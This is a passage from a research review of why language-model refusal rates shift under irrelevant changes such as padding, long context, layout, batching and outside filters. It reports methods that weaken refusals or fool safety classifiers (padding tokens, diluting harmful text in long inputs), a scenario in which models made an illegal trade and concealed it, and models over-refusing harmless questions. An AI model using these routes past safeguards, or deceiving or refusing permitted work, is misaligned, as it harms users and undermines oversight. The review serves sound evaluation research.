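The threshold fell in all four models, and none of the changes in sensitivity was statistically significant. Copying a model steered in a random direction had very little effect. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, a further test put any change in sensitivity within 0.12 either way, although that is a third of Gemma's starting value. The same test was inconclusive for the other two models, and Mistral's drop of 0.17 may not be negligible. Training on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity in all four models but also moved the threshold. The experiment therefore moved the threshold without a significant change in sensitivity,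 but did not do the reverse.

Much of the shift also came from the models becoming readier to say "Yes". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question and asked, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake, most of the change reversed as well. A lower refusal threshold might likewise partly be a stronger habit of opening with the stock apology, without any stricter standard for harm.

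The experiment bears on refusal only by analogy. None of its questions asks the model to judge whether a request is harmful, and the researchers changed the weights, whereas padding changes the input. The internal direction also seems largely distinct from the one for refusal. In a related steering test, the researchers removed its overlap with known directions for refusal, flattery and general engagement, and more than two-thirds of the effect remained in three models. Still, the experiment shows that a language model's threshold can move without much change in how well the model tells cases apart, so the same may be possible for refusal.

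Ordinary model development sometimes has a similar result. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was less likely to hold back, while d' hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32). Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both c and d' changed.

### Where the signal detection model may fail

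The formulas behind all these refusal results assume two equally wide bell curves. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested that assumption on three small open models answering factual questions, using the model's confidence as the score. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. Scores for correct answers spread more widely than scores for wrong ones, by nearly two to one in the most extreme case. Scores for harmful requests might likewise spread more widely than scores for harmless ones, since harmful requests range from mildly objectionable to catastrophic.

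If the two curves have unequal widths, d' changes even when only the threshold moves. In an invented example, a model's curve for harmful requests is 1.6 times as wide as its curve for harmless ones, and their centres are two units apart. Lowering the threshold by one unit could raise refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 83% and of harmless ones from 7% to 31%. The calculated d' would fall from 1.81 to 1.44, though the model ranks requests exactly as before.

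Dong and colleagues found an example of this when they tested whether Qwen3-8B could tell if a problem contained enough information to solve. After the change to the model's weights, its threshold moved by about 2 and d' rose by 0.72. But the probability that a randomly chosen "act" example scored higher than a randomly chosen "don't act" example, which does not depend on the threshold, changed by only about one percentage point. A threshold shift can therefore change d' even when sensitivity barely changes, and d' can stay steady when sensitivity does change. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that they assumed equal curves rather than tracing their shape.

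A setting that seems to control only the threshold may also have other effects. Cacioli tested whether temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, would move the threshold alone. Changing the temperature moved the threshold but also changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, partly because the model gives different answers at different temperatures.

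Refusal rates near 0% or 100% also make d' unreliable. Orca 2's starting d' of 2.5 rests on zero refusals among 100 harmless questions. If its true refusal rate was one in a thousand, its starting d' was about 3.0. A ceiling effect like the one in Kwon's test can make a pure threshold shift look like lost sensitivity. When the model already refuses nearly all harmful questions, lowering the threshold visibly raises refusals only on harmless ones, so the measured d' falls.

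The choice of harmless requests can matter more than any of this. In the fine-tuning experiment by Xue and colleagues, the same model's d' was well above zero when measured against everyday requests and below zero when measured against harmless requests that sound risky. The choice also affects c, because the midpoint between the curves moves when the requests change. Both numbers depend on the requests as well as the model, so a fair comparison has to use the same requests.

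A lower c could also mean either that the model's threshold for refusing has dropped or that the model now represents every request as more harmful. Better curves would not resolve this ambiguity, because both changes produce the same refusals. Psychologists have the same problem with people. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) asked participants to reproduce the contrast of a faint pattern as well as say whether they had seen one. Penalizing missed patterns heavily, or showing a pattern on 90% of trials, made participants say "present" more often without changing how strong the patterns looked to them. A brief visual cue beforehand did change how strong the patterns looked.

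For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to read the harm signal from its internal state. Asking the model to rate the harm may be less reliable, because having to decide whether to refuse might bias its ratings, much as mixing in yes-or-no trials biased the human participants' reproductions.

### What the view predicts

If an irrelevant change only moves the refusal threshold, refusals of harmless and harmful requests should rise or fall together, and d' should change little. It would be evidence against the view if one set rose while the other fell and both changes were too large to be due to chance.

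Zhang and colleagues test this view using a blank image, which carries no instruction. Within each set of requests, they compare how many switched from answered to refused with how many switched the other way. This comparison does not assume normal distributions. It can show whether refusals rose or fell together across the sets, but not whether sensitivity stayed the same.

The view also predicts that individual requests will switch between refusal and compliance in order, starting with those nearest the threshold. Testing this requires running each request many times to see how often the model refuses it. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* used only three wordings of each request, so most requests could have a refusal rate of only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Its finding that almost no requests had rates between 40% and 60% is therefore weak evidence that few are near the threshold.

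The view doesn't predict which way the threshold will move. It is consistent with a blank image making one model stricter and another more lenient, but it doesn't explain either shift. An explanation would have to show how a blank image affects the threshold.

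## The view that many shifts are noise, breakdown or outside filters

A refusal rate can change while the model's treatment of harm stays the same. A model's answers vary from run to run, a long or strange input can disrupt them, judges mislabel replies, and some companies run separate filters that block requests. The cue and threshold views may therefore often be wrong to assume that a changed refusal rate reflects how the model decides what to refuse. Several unrelated causes could also explain why the shifts are so irregular, with refusal rates moving in opposite directions in different models and effects reversing as inputs get longer.

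### Variation between runs

A model usually picks each token partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of answer.

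Those percentages overstate how often a model switches between refusing and complying. Larsen sorted replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers, so a move from a refusal to a heavily hedged answer counts as a switch. Treating partial answers as compliance cuts the average from 24.9% to 17.8%, and treating them as refusals cuts it to 11.4%. Some of the variation also comes from the judge. For two of the models, Larsen had a second judge label every reply. Keeping only the replies on which both judges agreed cut the figure from 26.8% to 17.5%.

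The unstable requests were mostly ones whose harm is debatable. A request counted as unstable if no label covered at least 16 of its 20 replies. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The threshold view would predict this if debatable requests lie near the threshold.

Between 5% and 12% of the requests got different labels across five runs at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference because the model always picks the likeliest token.

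### How other users' requests can change an answer

Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant figures, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch because this uses the chips more efficiently. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, can divide up the work differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions and slightly alters the results. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, these tiny differences can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. When one candidate begins an apology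 and the other begins an answer, the model can refuse a request in one batch and comply with it in another.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* concludes, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the same input can produce different outputs because the load on a server varies, and the batch size varies with it. A user therefore can't control this source of variation by repeating exactly the same input. The post rejects the common explanation that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order.

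Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how much batching affects refusal. Three small models answered the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of 1 to 32. Automated scoring found that safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, which seemed to show that refusal is unusually fragile.

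The difference mostly disappeared on closer inspection. Kadadekar's hand review of 63 apparent changes found only 17 real ones, and many of the others were reworded refusals. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although only one person did the review. In a larger test of 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, and no model's safety labels changed in more than 2.39% of cases.

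Kadadekar also tested the rounding explanation by rerunning 55 of the cases that had changed. Of these, 22 changed again with standard software, but none did with kernels designed to give the same result at any batch size. This is good evidence for the rounding explanation, at least in small models on that one system.

### How far chance can move a refusal rate

Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so even many of them may barely change the refusal rate. Suppose a quarter of all requests had an even chance of being refused on each run, which is more instability than Larsen found. The refusal rates of two runs of 876 requests would then be within about 2.3 percentage points of each other more than 95% of the time. For a set the size of AgentHarm's 176 public harmful samples, the range would be about 5 points, and only about 10 even if every request had an even chance of being refused.

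GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose by about 35 points after Hadeliya and colleagues added random tokens, and the spaced digits produced a difference of 44 points. Random variation in a model's answers can't plausibly explain either result, but it could explain some smaller changes, such as the slight dip in DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals before its input neared the maximum length.

The choice of requests also introduces chance variation. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that 75 successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 58%. This matters a great deal when two studies use different requests, but less when one study gives the same requests with and without an irrelevant change, because each request is then compared with itself.

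In that design, the direction of the switches helps show whether chance could explain them. If 100 requests switch by chance alone, roughly 40 to 60 of them should switch towards refusal. A 90 to 10 split would be very hard to attribute to chance, even if the set was so large that the overall rate moved by only a few points.

### Empty, garbled and late answers

Breakdown is a more likely explanation than chance for large shifts, especially since long inputs can also reduce a model's general ability. A model that breaks down may return nothing, write nonsense or answer a different question. These failures aren't refusals in the ordinary sense, but every study has to decide how to classify them.

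Studies differ in how they count empty, very short or garbled responses. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a study of spoken requests, instructs its judge to treat an empty response as a refusal. The main judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) is a keyword search that counts anything under ten characters as a refusal, along with technical errors and blocks by the provider. The simpler of two judges in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) sets the limit at 50 characters, a figure chosen without validation. By contrast, Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, labels gibberish separately and counts it as a non-refusal.

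These rules can reverse the direction of a shift. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of harmful requests, and padding then makes 20% of its replies empty, regardless of the request, but changes nothing else. Half of the remaining 80% are still refusals. The refusal rate therefore rises from 50% to 60% if empty replies count as refusals, and falls to 40% if they count as non-refusals.

*TukaBench* (2026), which tests models in African languages, avoids this problem with a third label, "deflected", for replies that neither refuse nor substantially answer, often because the model seems not to have understood. Deflection is hard to distinguish from the other two outcomes, though. In *SpeechJBB*, which also has this label, the judge and the human annotators confused refusals with successful jailbreaks in only 2 of 360 comparisons, but confused one or the other with deflection in 52. *Identically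 Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) instead checks replies for coherence before judging them. But leaving out incoherent replies alters the mix of requests if the change garbles some types of request more than others.

A judge that looks for stock phrases can also mistake a statement of inability for a refusal. For example, "I cannot open that file" may be an honest report of a failed task. A judge can also miss a refusal when a model understands a request but avoids it by pretending to be confused.

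Some replies begin to comply and refuse only later. A judge that reads just the opening would count these as compliance, while one that searches the whole reply for refusal phrases would count them as refusals, however much harmful detail came first. Larsen stopped replies at 512 tokens, so any refusal after that point would not have been recorded. An irrelevant change that made a model write a longer introduction could therefore lower its measured refusal rate without changing how its answers end.

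### What agreement between judges can show

Judges disagree even when the replies are coherent. Bin Safi had eight judges label the same 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B to harmful requests in various jailbreak framings. The table shows five of the judges, who labelled almost all the other replies evasive.

| Judge | Labelled refusal | Labelled compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0% | 0.0% |
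| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.4% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.0% | 0.9% |

The refusal rate varies by 18 points although the replies are identical. The instructions to the judge matter almost as much. On another set of replies, the share that Claude Opus 5 labelled as non-refusals rose by 16 points after Bin Safi decided how to treat unclear cases and reconciled separate labelling sessions. One unclear case was a reply that explained how to protect card data when the request asked how to steal it.

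However, a judge's errors can create an apparent shift only if its error rates change with the input or the style of the reply. Suppose a judge misses 5% of real refusals and mislabels 5% of other replies as refusals, both with and without padding. A real shift of 35 points would appear as 31.5 points, and if there were no real shift, none would appear.

Judges do make such errors. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies and found that the gap between their results varied with the attack and the model, reaching 25% for some attacks. The smaller judges in Bin Safi's study did especially badly when a harmful answer was written as fiction. If a blank image or a long preamble makes a model write in a different style, the judge's error rate may also change.

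High agreement between judges does not show that each one labels replies reliably. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78.0% of the 900 replies, although it never used the compliance label. A judge that called everything a refusal would have scored 71.6%. Agreement also depends on what the judges are asked to decide. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other judges matched the study's own judges on 94% to 95% of replies when deciding whether a model had refused a harmless request, but on only 85% to 91% when deciding whether a model had complied with a harmful one.

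Agreement also doesn't show that a judge's errors balance out. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies, and all five of its errors were safe replies that it labelled compliant. Two judges can also make the same mistake. For an irrelevant change, the important test is whether a second judge's labels show a similar shift, which they can even if they differ from the first judge's on many individual replies.

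### The digits that a filter refused

The best example of a large shift that probably reveals little about the model is in Desyatirikov's September 2026 audit of Claude Fable 5.1. The service refused 44% of requests with spaced digits, under the category "cyber", and none with compact digits. Two other Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, refused none of the more than 8,000 spaced-digit requests they received.

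Anthropic's documentation strongly suggests a filter. According to *Refusals and fallback*, the category names the policy area that triggered a safety classifier, Anthropic's term for such a filter. The page lists Fable 5.1 among the models with these classifiers, but not Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that the checks cover everything the model reads and are "intentionally broad".

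The refusals are hard to connect with harm. Desyatirikov used nine versions of the number that differed only in their last digit, and first-round refusals ranged from 78 for one digit to 177 for another. With 25 spaced digits, the service refused 0.1% of requests. With 28, it refused 48% for one number and 96% for another. In a related test that asked for repeated digits, the wording "the digit 7 written twelve times in a row" drew a refusal in all eight attempts, while "the number made of twelve copies of the digit 7" drew none in 936.

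Desyatirikov says the comparison between spaced and compact digits suggests but doesn't prove that the prompt triggered the filter. The expected answer was the same in both conditions, so a filter applied only to the answer should have treated them alike. But Anthropic's classifiers can also stop an answer partway through. The service reports how many tokens the model had produced, which might have settled the question, but Desyatirikov didn't record those counts.

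Desyatirikov repeated the test in November 2026 on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and none of them refused. Anthropic lists both 5.5 models as having classifiers, so having a classifier isn't enough to produce the effect. The company sets safeguards separately for each model and policy area. The repeat didn't include Fable 5.1, so it doesn't show that the effect had ended.

The cue and threshold views might still apply to the filter. For example, long strings of separated characters may resemble the encoded text people use to disguise requests, and the filter may have learned to react to them. That would be a finding about the filter, not about how Fable 5.1 weighs harm.

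Filters also change over time. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (Understanding AI) reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter on the earlier Fable 5 but got a normal answer within days. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Researchers who test the original requests one week and the altered ones the next could mistake a filter update for an effect of the alteration.

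### Controls that would rule out each explanation

No single control deals with all these explanations, but each has a fairly direct test.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Run both versions of every request several times | The shift is much larger than the differences between repeats |
| Breakdown | Measure capability under the same change, and test harmless requests | Capability holds steady while refusal moves, and harmless requests still get sensible answers |
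| Judge error | Add a second judge, and have people read a sample without knowing which version produced each reply | Both judges and the readers find a similar shift |
| Outside filter | Run an open model without filters | The shift remains |

The capability score should come from ordinary questions with known answers, asked with the same padding, spacing or image. Kadadekar's design does this for batching. If capability and refusal both fall, the model may have broken down, but this isn't proof, because the same change could also have moved the refusal threshold.

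Harmless requests can also help show whether a model has lost track of its input, because it should then give more empty or confused replies to them as well as to harmful requests. But refusals of both kinds of request also rise when the threshold for refusing drops, so the researcher has to read the replies and not just count them.

The second judge should preferably be a model from a different developer, since related models may share errors. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking around 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. Here, around 100 for each version of the input would be a reasonable minimum.

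The filter control is the hardest to apply to commercial models, because outsiders usually can't switch the filter off. They can at least separate its refusals from the model's own. According to Anthropic's guide for its Claude 4 models, a classifier's refusal carries a special stop code, unlike a refusal that the model writes as ordinary text. Researchers should also check whether the app has automatically switched models. In Anthropic's consumer apps, a blocked Fable request can go to an Opus model, so they would be measuring the wrong model's refusals.

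## Does the direction of the shift depend on format, length or position?

Few studies of long, padded or reworded inputs use all of those controls, but together the studies show which changes matter. The direction of a shift depends more on the model than on the type of change. Longer inputs make some models refuse more and others less, and a layout that increases refusals in one model can reduce them in another.

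### Long padding in agent tasks

Hadeliya and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, using AgentHarm's multi-step tasks. They chose the easiest version of each task, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call. That left 44 harmful tasks, plus harmless ones for comparison. All four models could do these tasks without padding, so any failures after padding was added should be due to the padding. The table shows the results when random tokens followed the task.

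| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, lower again at 800,000 | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, and further at 800,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near its maximum length | Fell by 10 points |
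| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects the paper's conflicting figures.

Grok 4 Fast did not get better at harmful tasks as it refused less. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Failed attempts count as non-refusals, so they probably account for some of the fall in refusals. But refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, well before the scores collapsed, so failed attempts may not explain all of it.

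GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its starting value, apparently because the model refused more of them and also did worse at the ones it attempted. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, and its score on harmless tasks halved. If its ability on harmful tasks also halved, the two changes together would reduce its score on them to 60/95 × 0.5, or about 32%, of its starting value.

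The slight dip in DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate may be chance, since one task out of 44 changes the rate by 2.3 percentage points. But its score on harmful tasks rose over the same range, which is consistent with a real fall in refusals. The results by type of harm are even less certain, because the 44 tasks are split across eight categories. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities jumped at around 50,000 tokens, earlier than in other categories.

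In Hadeliya and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Scores for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast fell more slowly when the padding came before the task. These scores measure how well the models completed the harmful tasks, so a lower score could mean more refusals, more failed attempts or both. The study therefore doesn't show whether position changes refusal.

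Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the added refusals. They also could not rule out filters, since they reached most of the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers. A small share of the refusals came only after the model had begun to use tools, so it could already have carried out part of a harmful task. Longer inputs increased that share, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

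All four models are more than a year old, so the exact lengths and rates probably don't apply to current models. The study is still good evidence that one kind of padding can have opposite effects in different models.

### Padding tokens that reach the model by mistake

When servers process requests in a batch, they add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all the requests are the same length. A setting called a mask makes the model ignore these tokens. If the software omits the mask, the model processes them as part of the input.

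Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, imitated this error in ten open models by treating up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt as real input. They report safety results for Llama 3.1 8B on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The model mostly refused with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but gave harmful answers to 77.5% of the requests with 128.

Breakdown is a poor explanation for this result. Some older and smaller models did break down. Llama 2 7B, for instance, returned an empty reply to a simple question after eight padding tokens and nonsense after 16. But Llama 3.1 8B held up much better, and a separate classifier labelled its answers harmful, which would be unlikely if they were nonsense.

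Himelstein and colleagues did not measure refusal of harmless requests, so padding could have changed either the models' threshold for refusing or how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In most of the ten models, padding made the internal states for harmful and harmless prompts slightly less distinct, but the effect did not grow consistently with the number of padding tokens.

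Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that meaningless filler text can also weaken refusal in open models. The effect rises and falls as the input grows. It appeared mostly when the prompt also contained a non-neutral instruction, so the filler was usually not the only pressure on the model to comply.

### Harmful requests inside long texts

Ordinary text has much less effect on most recent models, at least when the harmful request is easy to recognize. As a control, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) placed each of 100 harmful AdvBench requests, stated in full, at a random position in unrelated book text and measured how often a model's reply did not fully carry out the request.

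Without the book text, none of the 15 models fully carried out any of the requests. With 64,000 tokens of it, the share of replies that did not fully carry out the request was still 95% on average, and nine models stayed at 98% or above. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, falling to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same developer, stayed at 96%.

This measure treats a refusal, a confused reply and a partly harmful answer alike, so it is not a refusal rate and may overstate how often models still refuse when inputs are long. When Fu and colleagues hid harmless requests in the same way, gpt-oss-20b correctly identified 95% of them without book text but only 75% with 64,000 tokens of it. If the model also missed some harmful requests, its 99% result would partly reflect requests it never found.

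Small differences in length seem to matter little. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification* (2026) examines models' refusals to rewrite hateful sentences in a harmless form. In all five non-English languages with reported results, the wrongly refused sentences were about as long as the rest. The comparison uses naturally occurring texts, so it doesn't isolate length, but it gives no reason to expect a few extra words to cause refusals.

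### Questions that models decline as unanswerable

Long inputs can also make models decline harmless questions. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated an encyclopedia of fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, then gave models about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens of it. In some questions, Eliav asked the model to confirm a false premise, such as the wrong width for a star. The right response was to correct the error. The table shows how often the models declined to answer instead.

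| Model | 2,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

The questions are harmless and the models typically decline for lack of information, so these are not safety refusals. The results still show that length can make a model decline more often even when the input contains nothing harmful.

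The questions at each length came from different parts of the encyclopedia, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the ups and downs. Eliav checked this by repeating the same 20 questions at every length, and the overall rise remained.

Poor recall of the text doesn't explain all of the rise. At 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of direct questions about the encyclopedia correctly, yet Haiku declined 70% of the questions with false premises. It could find facts in a text of that length but often did not use them to correct the user. At 128,000 tokens, its recall was also worse, particularly when the text had no special formatting.

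Eliav gave each model the same facts in four layouts: plain lines, prose, tables, and Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. At the longest inputs, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash declined more questions with Markdown or prose than with plain lines or tables. Haiku and Qwen 27B showed the reverse at shorter lengths. Token counts don't explain these differences, since tables used the most tokens and plain lines the fewest, yet both differed from Markdown and prose in the same direction. Claude Fable 5.1's service showed a larger layout effect when it refused the spaced digits, but a filter probably caused that.

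The effect of position also differed between models in Eliav's other experiment, though that experiment measured how well they followed instructions, not how often they refused. Moving 160 writing rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7.

### Rewording a request

Rewording is a less clean test of length than padding because it can also change the meaning. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, by Aithos, a foundation that studies the reliability of AI decisions, describes an unusually large test of rewordings. The test started from an insider-trading scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in November 2023. In their experiment, GPT-4 often traded on inside information and then concealed that it had done so.

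Aithos wrote 200 versions of the scenario: 50 much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran each version 100 times on each model and recorded how often the model carried out the illegal trade. The results fell into several patterns.

- Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade, whatever the wording.
- Llama 2 made it more often as the prompt grew longer.
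- Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3 and Qwen 2 made it most often with the published wording and versions of similar length, and less often with much shorter or longer ones.
- Qwen 3 almost never made it with much shorter or longer versions, but did so in about 31% of runs with the published wording.
- Llama 3.3 almost never made it with much shorter versions but did so in over 85% of runs with the published wording. Its rates for longer versions were lower but varied widely.

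With 100 runs per wording, these differences are too large to be due to chance. Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 saw the published scenario in training and became more likely to act it out. But some of the older models also did worst near the published wording, although their training data predates it. For those models, Aithos suggests that the original happens to combine length, structure and framing in a way that encourages the trade.

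That explanation could also apply to the newer models. Scheurer and colleagues presumably published a scenario that worked well, so many rewordings would probably work less well even if no model had seen the original. Much shorter versions also have less room for the pressure that the original puts on the model. The results show that wording can greatly affect some models, but they don't isolate the effect of length.

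Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied over-refusal instead in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They asked 16 open models to do three harmless labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive, from the point of view of one of 15 personas. They worded the instructions in nine ways and compared the effects of model, task, persona and phrasing.

The choice of model affected refusal most, followed by the task, the persona and then the phrasing. On the offensiveness task, refusal rates ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama 2 13B. The influence of personas shrank in newer Llama and Qwen models but not in Gemma 2, which refused more than the first Gemma models.

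Phrasing ranks low overall, but it has a large effect in a few models. Three of the nine wordings let the model answer freely, while the other six told it to reply only with a label. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the offensiveness requests under the three open wordings and 17% overall, and Gemma 2 9B refused 40% and 13%. The open wordings made up about a third of the requests, so almost all of both models' refusals must have come from them. Averaging over 16 models makes this effect look minor because several of them hardly ever refuse.

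Some of these replies may not have been refusals. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, and they counted any reply beginning with "No," as a refusal. Two of the three open wordings asked whether a given persona would classify a text in a certain way, which a model could answer with "No". The third was harder to answer that way, and it drew fewer refusals. An instruction to reply only with a label also changes the content of the request as well as its format.

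### Why length might change refusal

Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that very long inputs are unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly on short inputs. This fits the sharp changes near some models' maximum lengths, including DeepSeek-V3.1's jump in refusals. But Haiku 4.5 declined 70% of Eliav's false-premise questions at 64,000 tokens, well short of its 200,000-token limit. Length also can't explain the effect of 128 padding tokens, although those tokens were unfamiliar too, because training normally hides them from the model. Unfamiliarity also doesn't predict the direction of the shift, because an unfamiliar input could make a model either ignore its safety training or fall back on refusing.

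Hadeliya and colleagues also suggest that padding after a task does more damage because it separates the task from the answer. This may well explain why the models performed worse with the padding there, but it doesn't explain the results of Himelstein and colleagues, who put padding tokens before the request and so left its distance from the answer unchanged.

Loss of capability is a good explanation for part of Grok 4 Fast's results, but not for the results of models that still give coherent answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave answers that a classifier recognized as harmful, and Haiku declined questions at a length where its recall was still almost perfect.

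Research on safety classifiers supports the more specific explanation that a large amount of harmless text dilutes the harmful part. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short safe and unsafe texts in Wikipedia passages, with total lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. They tested 15 classifiers, counting the strict and loose settings of some models separately. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of unsafe texts that the classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of safe texts they correctly passed fell by only 1 point.

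To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues repeated each unsafe text until it filled the whole input. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, whereas it fell from 76% to 25% when Wikipedia text filled the space. Length therefore has some effect of its own, but most of the loss with Wikipedia text came from the shrinking share of unsafe text.

They then measured attention in six of the classifiers. When a model processes a token, it divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens available to it, which determines how much each one contributes to the result. As the Wikipedia text grew, the attention on the unsafe text at the point of decision fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. Restricting the classifiers to the unsafe text raised detection on long inputs from 48% to 70%. Restricting them to the same amount of random filler lowered detection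 to 24%, so shortening the input helped only when it kept the unsafe text.

Splitting long inputs into short pieces and checking each separately also restored most of the lost performance. This is strong evidence for dilution because splitting changes the proposed cause.

In prompts, detection was better when the unsafe text was at the beginning or end than in the middle, by about 31 points at 16,000 words. Distance from the decision therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem, since that would have made text at the beginning hardest to detect. The advantage of the end shrank sharply at 32,000 words, so the effect of position also depends on length.

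Dilution can change both sensitivity and the threshold. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, is a good case for calculating both because it gave no unreadable outputs at the longest length. If we count a flag as a refusal, its sensitivity (d') fell from about 1.8 to just over 1 between the shortest and longest inputs, while its threshold (c) rose from 0.5 to 1.6. It became worse at telling unsafe texts from safe ones and less likely to flag either kind.

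This result may not apply to chat models, because a classifier has to label a whole text, most of which is harmless in this experiment, whereas a chat model has to find the user's request and respond to it. Book text had little effect on most of the models that Fu and colleagues tested, which suggests that chat models often do this well. Still, dilution could explain some falls in refusal, perhaps including Gemini 3 Flash's.

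It can't easily explain why GPT-4.1-nano refused more. A better candidate is the reluctance Eliav found, where a long input makes a model decline even harmless questions. Eliav speculates that training which penalizes confident mistakes pushes models towards not answering when they are unsure. Testing this would require giving the same questions to a base model and to a version with further training. If only the further-trained version declined more as the input grew, training would be the likely cause. If both did, the more likely cause would be how models process long inputs.

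If filler hides the harm in a request and length also makes a model more likely to refuse, the direction of the shift could depend on which effect is stronger. The refusal rate can fall further in a model that already refuses most harmful requests, and can rise further in one that rarely refuses. This matches the starting refusal rates of Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1-nano, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

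The table summarizes the direction of each shift. Most of the studies report refusal for either harmful or harmless requests, but not both, so we can't tell from their results whether a model became more or less willing to refuse overall or became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Change | Models | Requests measured | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens after an agent task (Hadeliya and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-nano, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5 | Mainly harmful | More refusal, then less, in GPT-4.1-nano; less in Grok 4 Fast; a slight dip, then more, in DeepSeek-V3.1; no fall in GPT-5 |
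| Padding tokens processed as input (Himelstein and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful | Less refusal |
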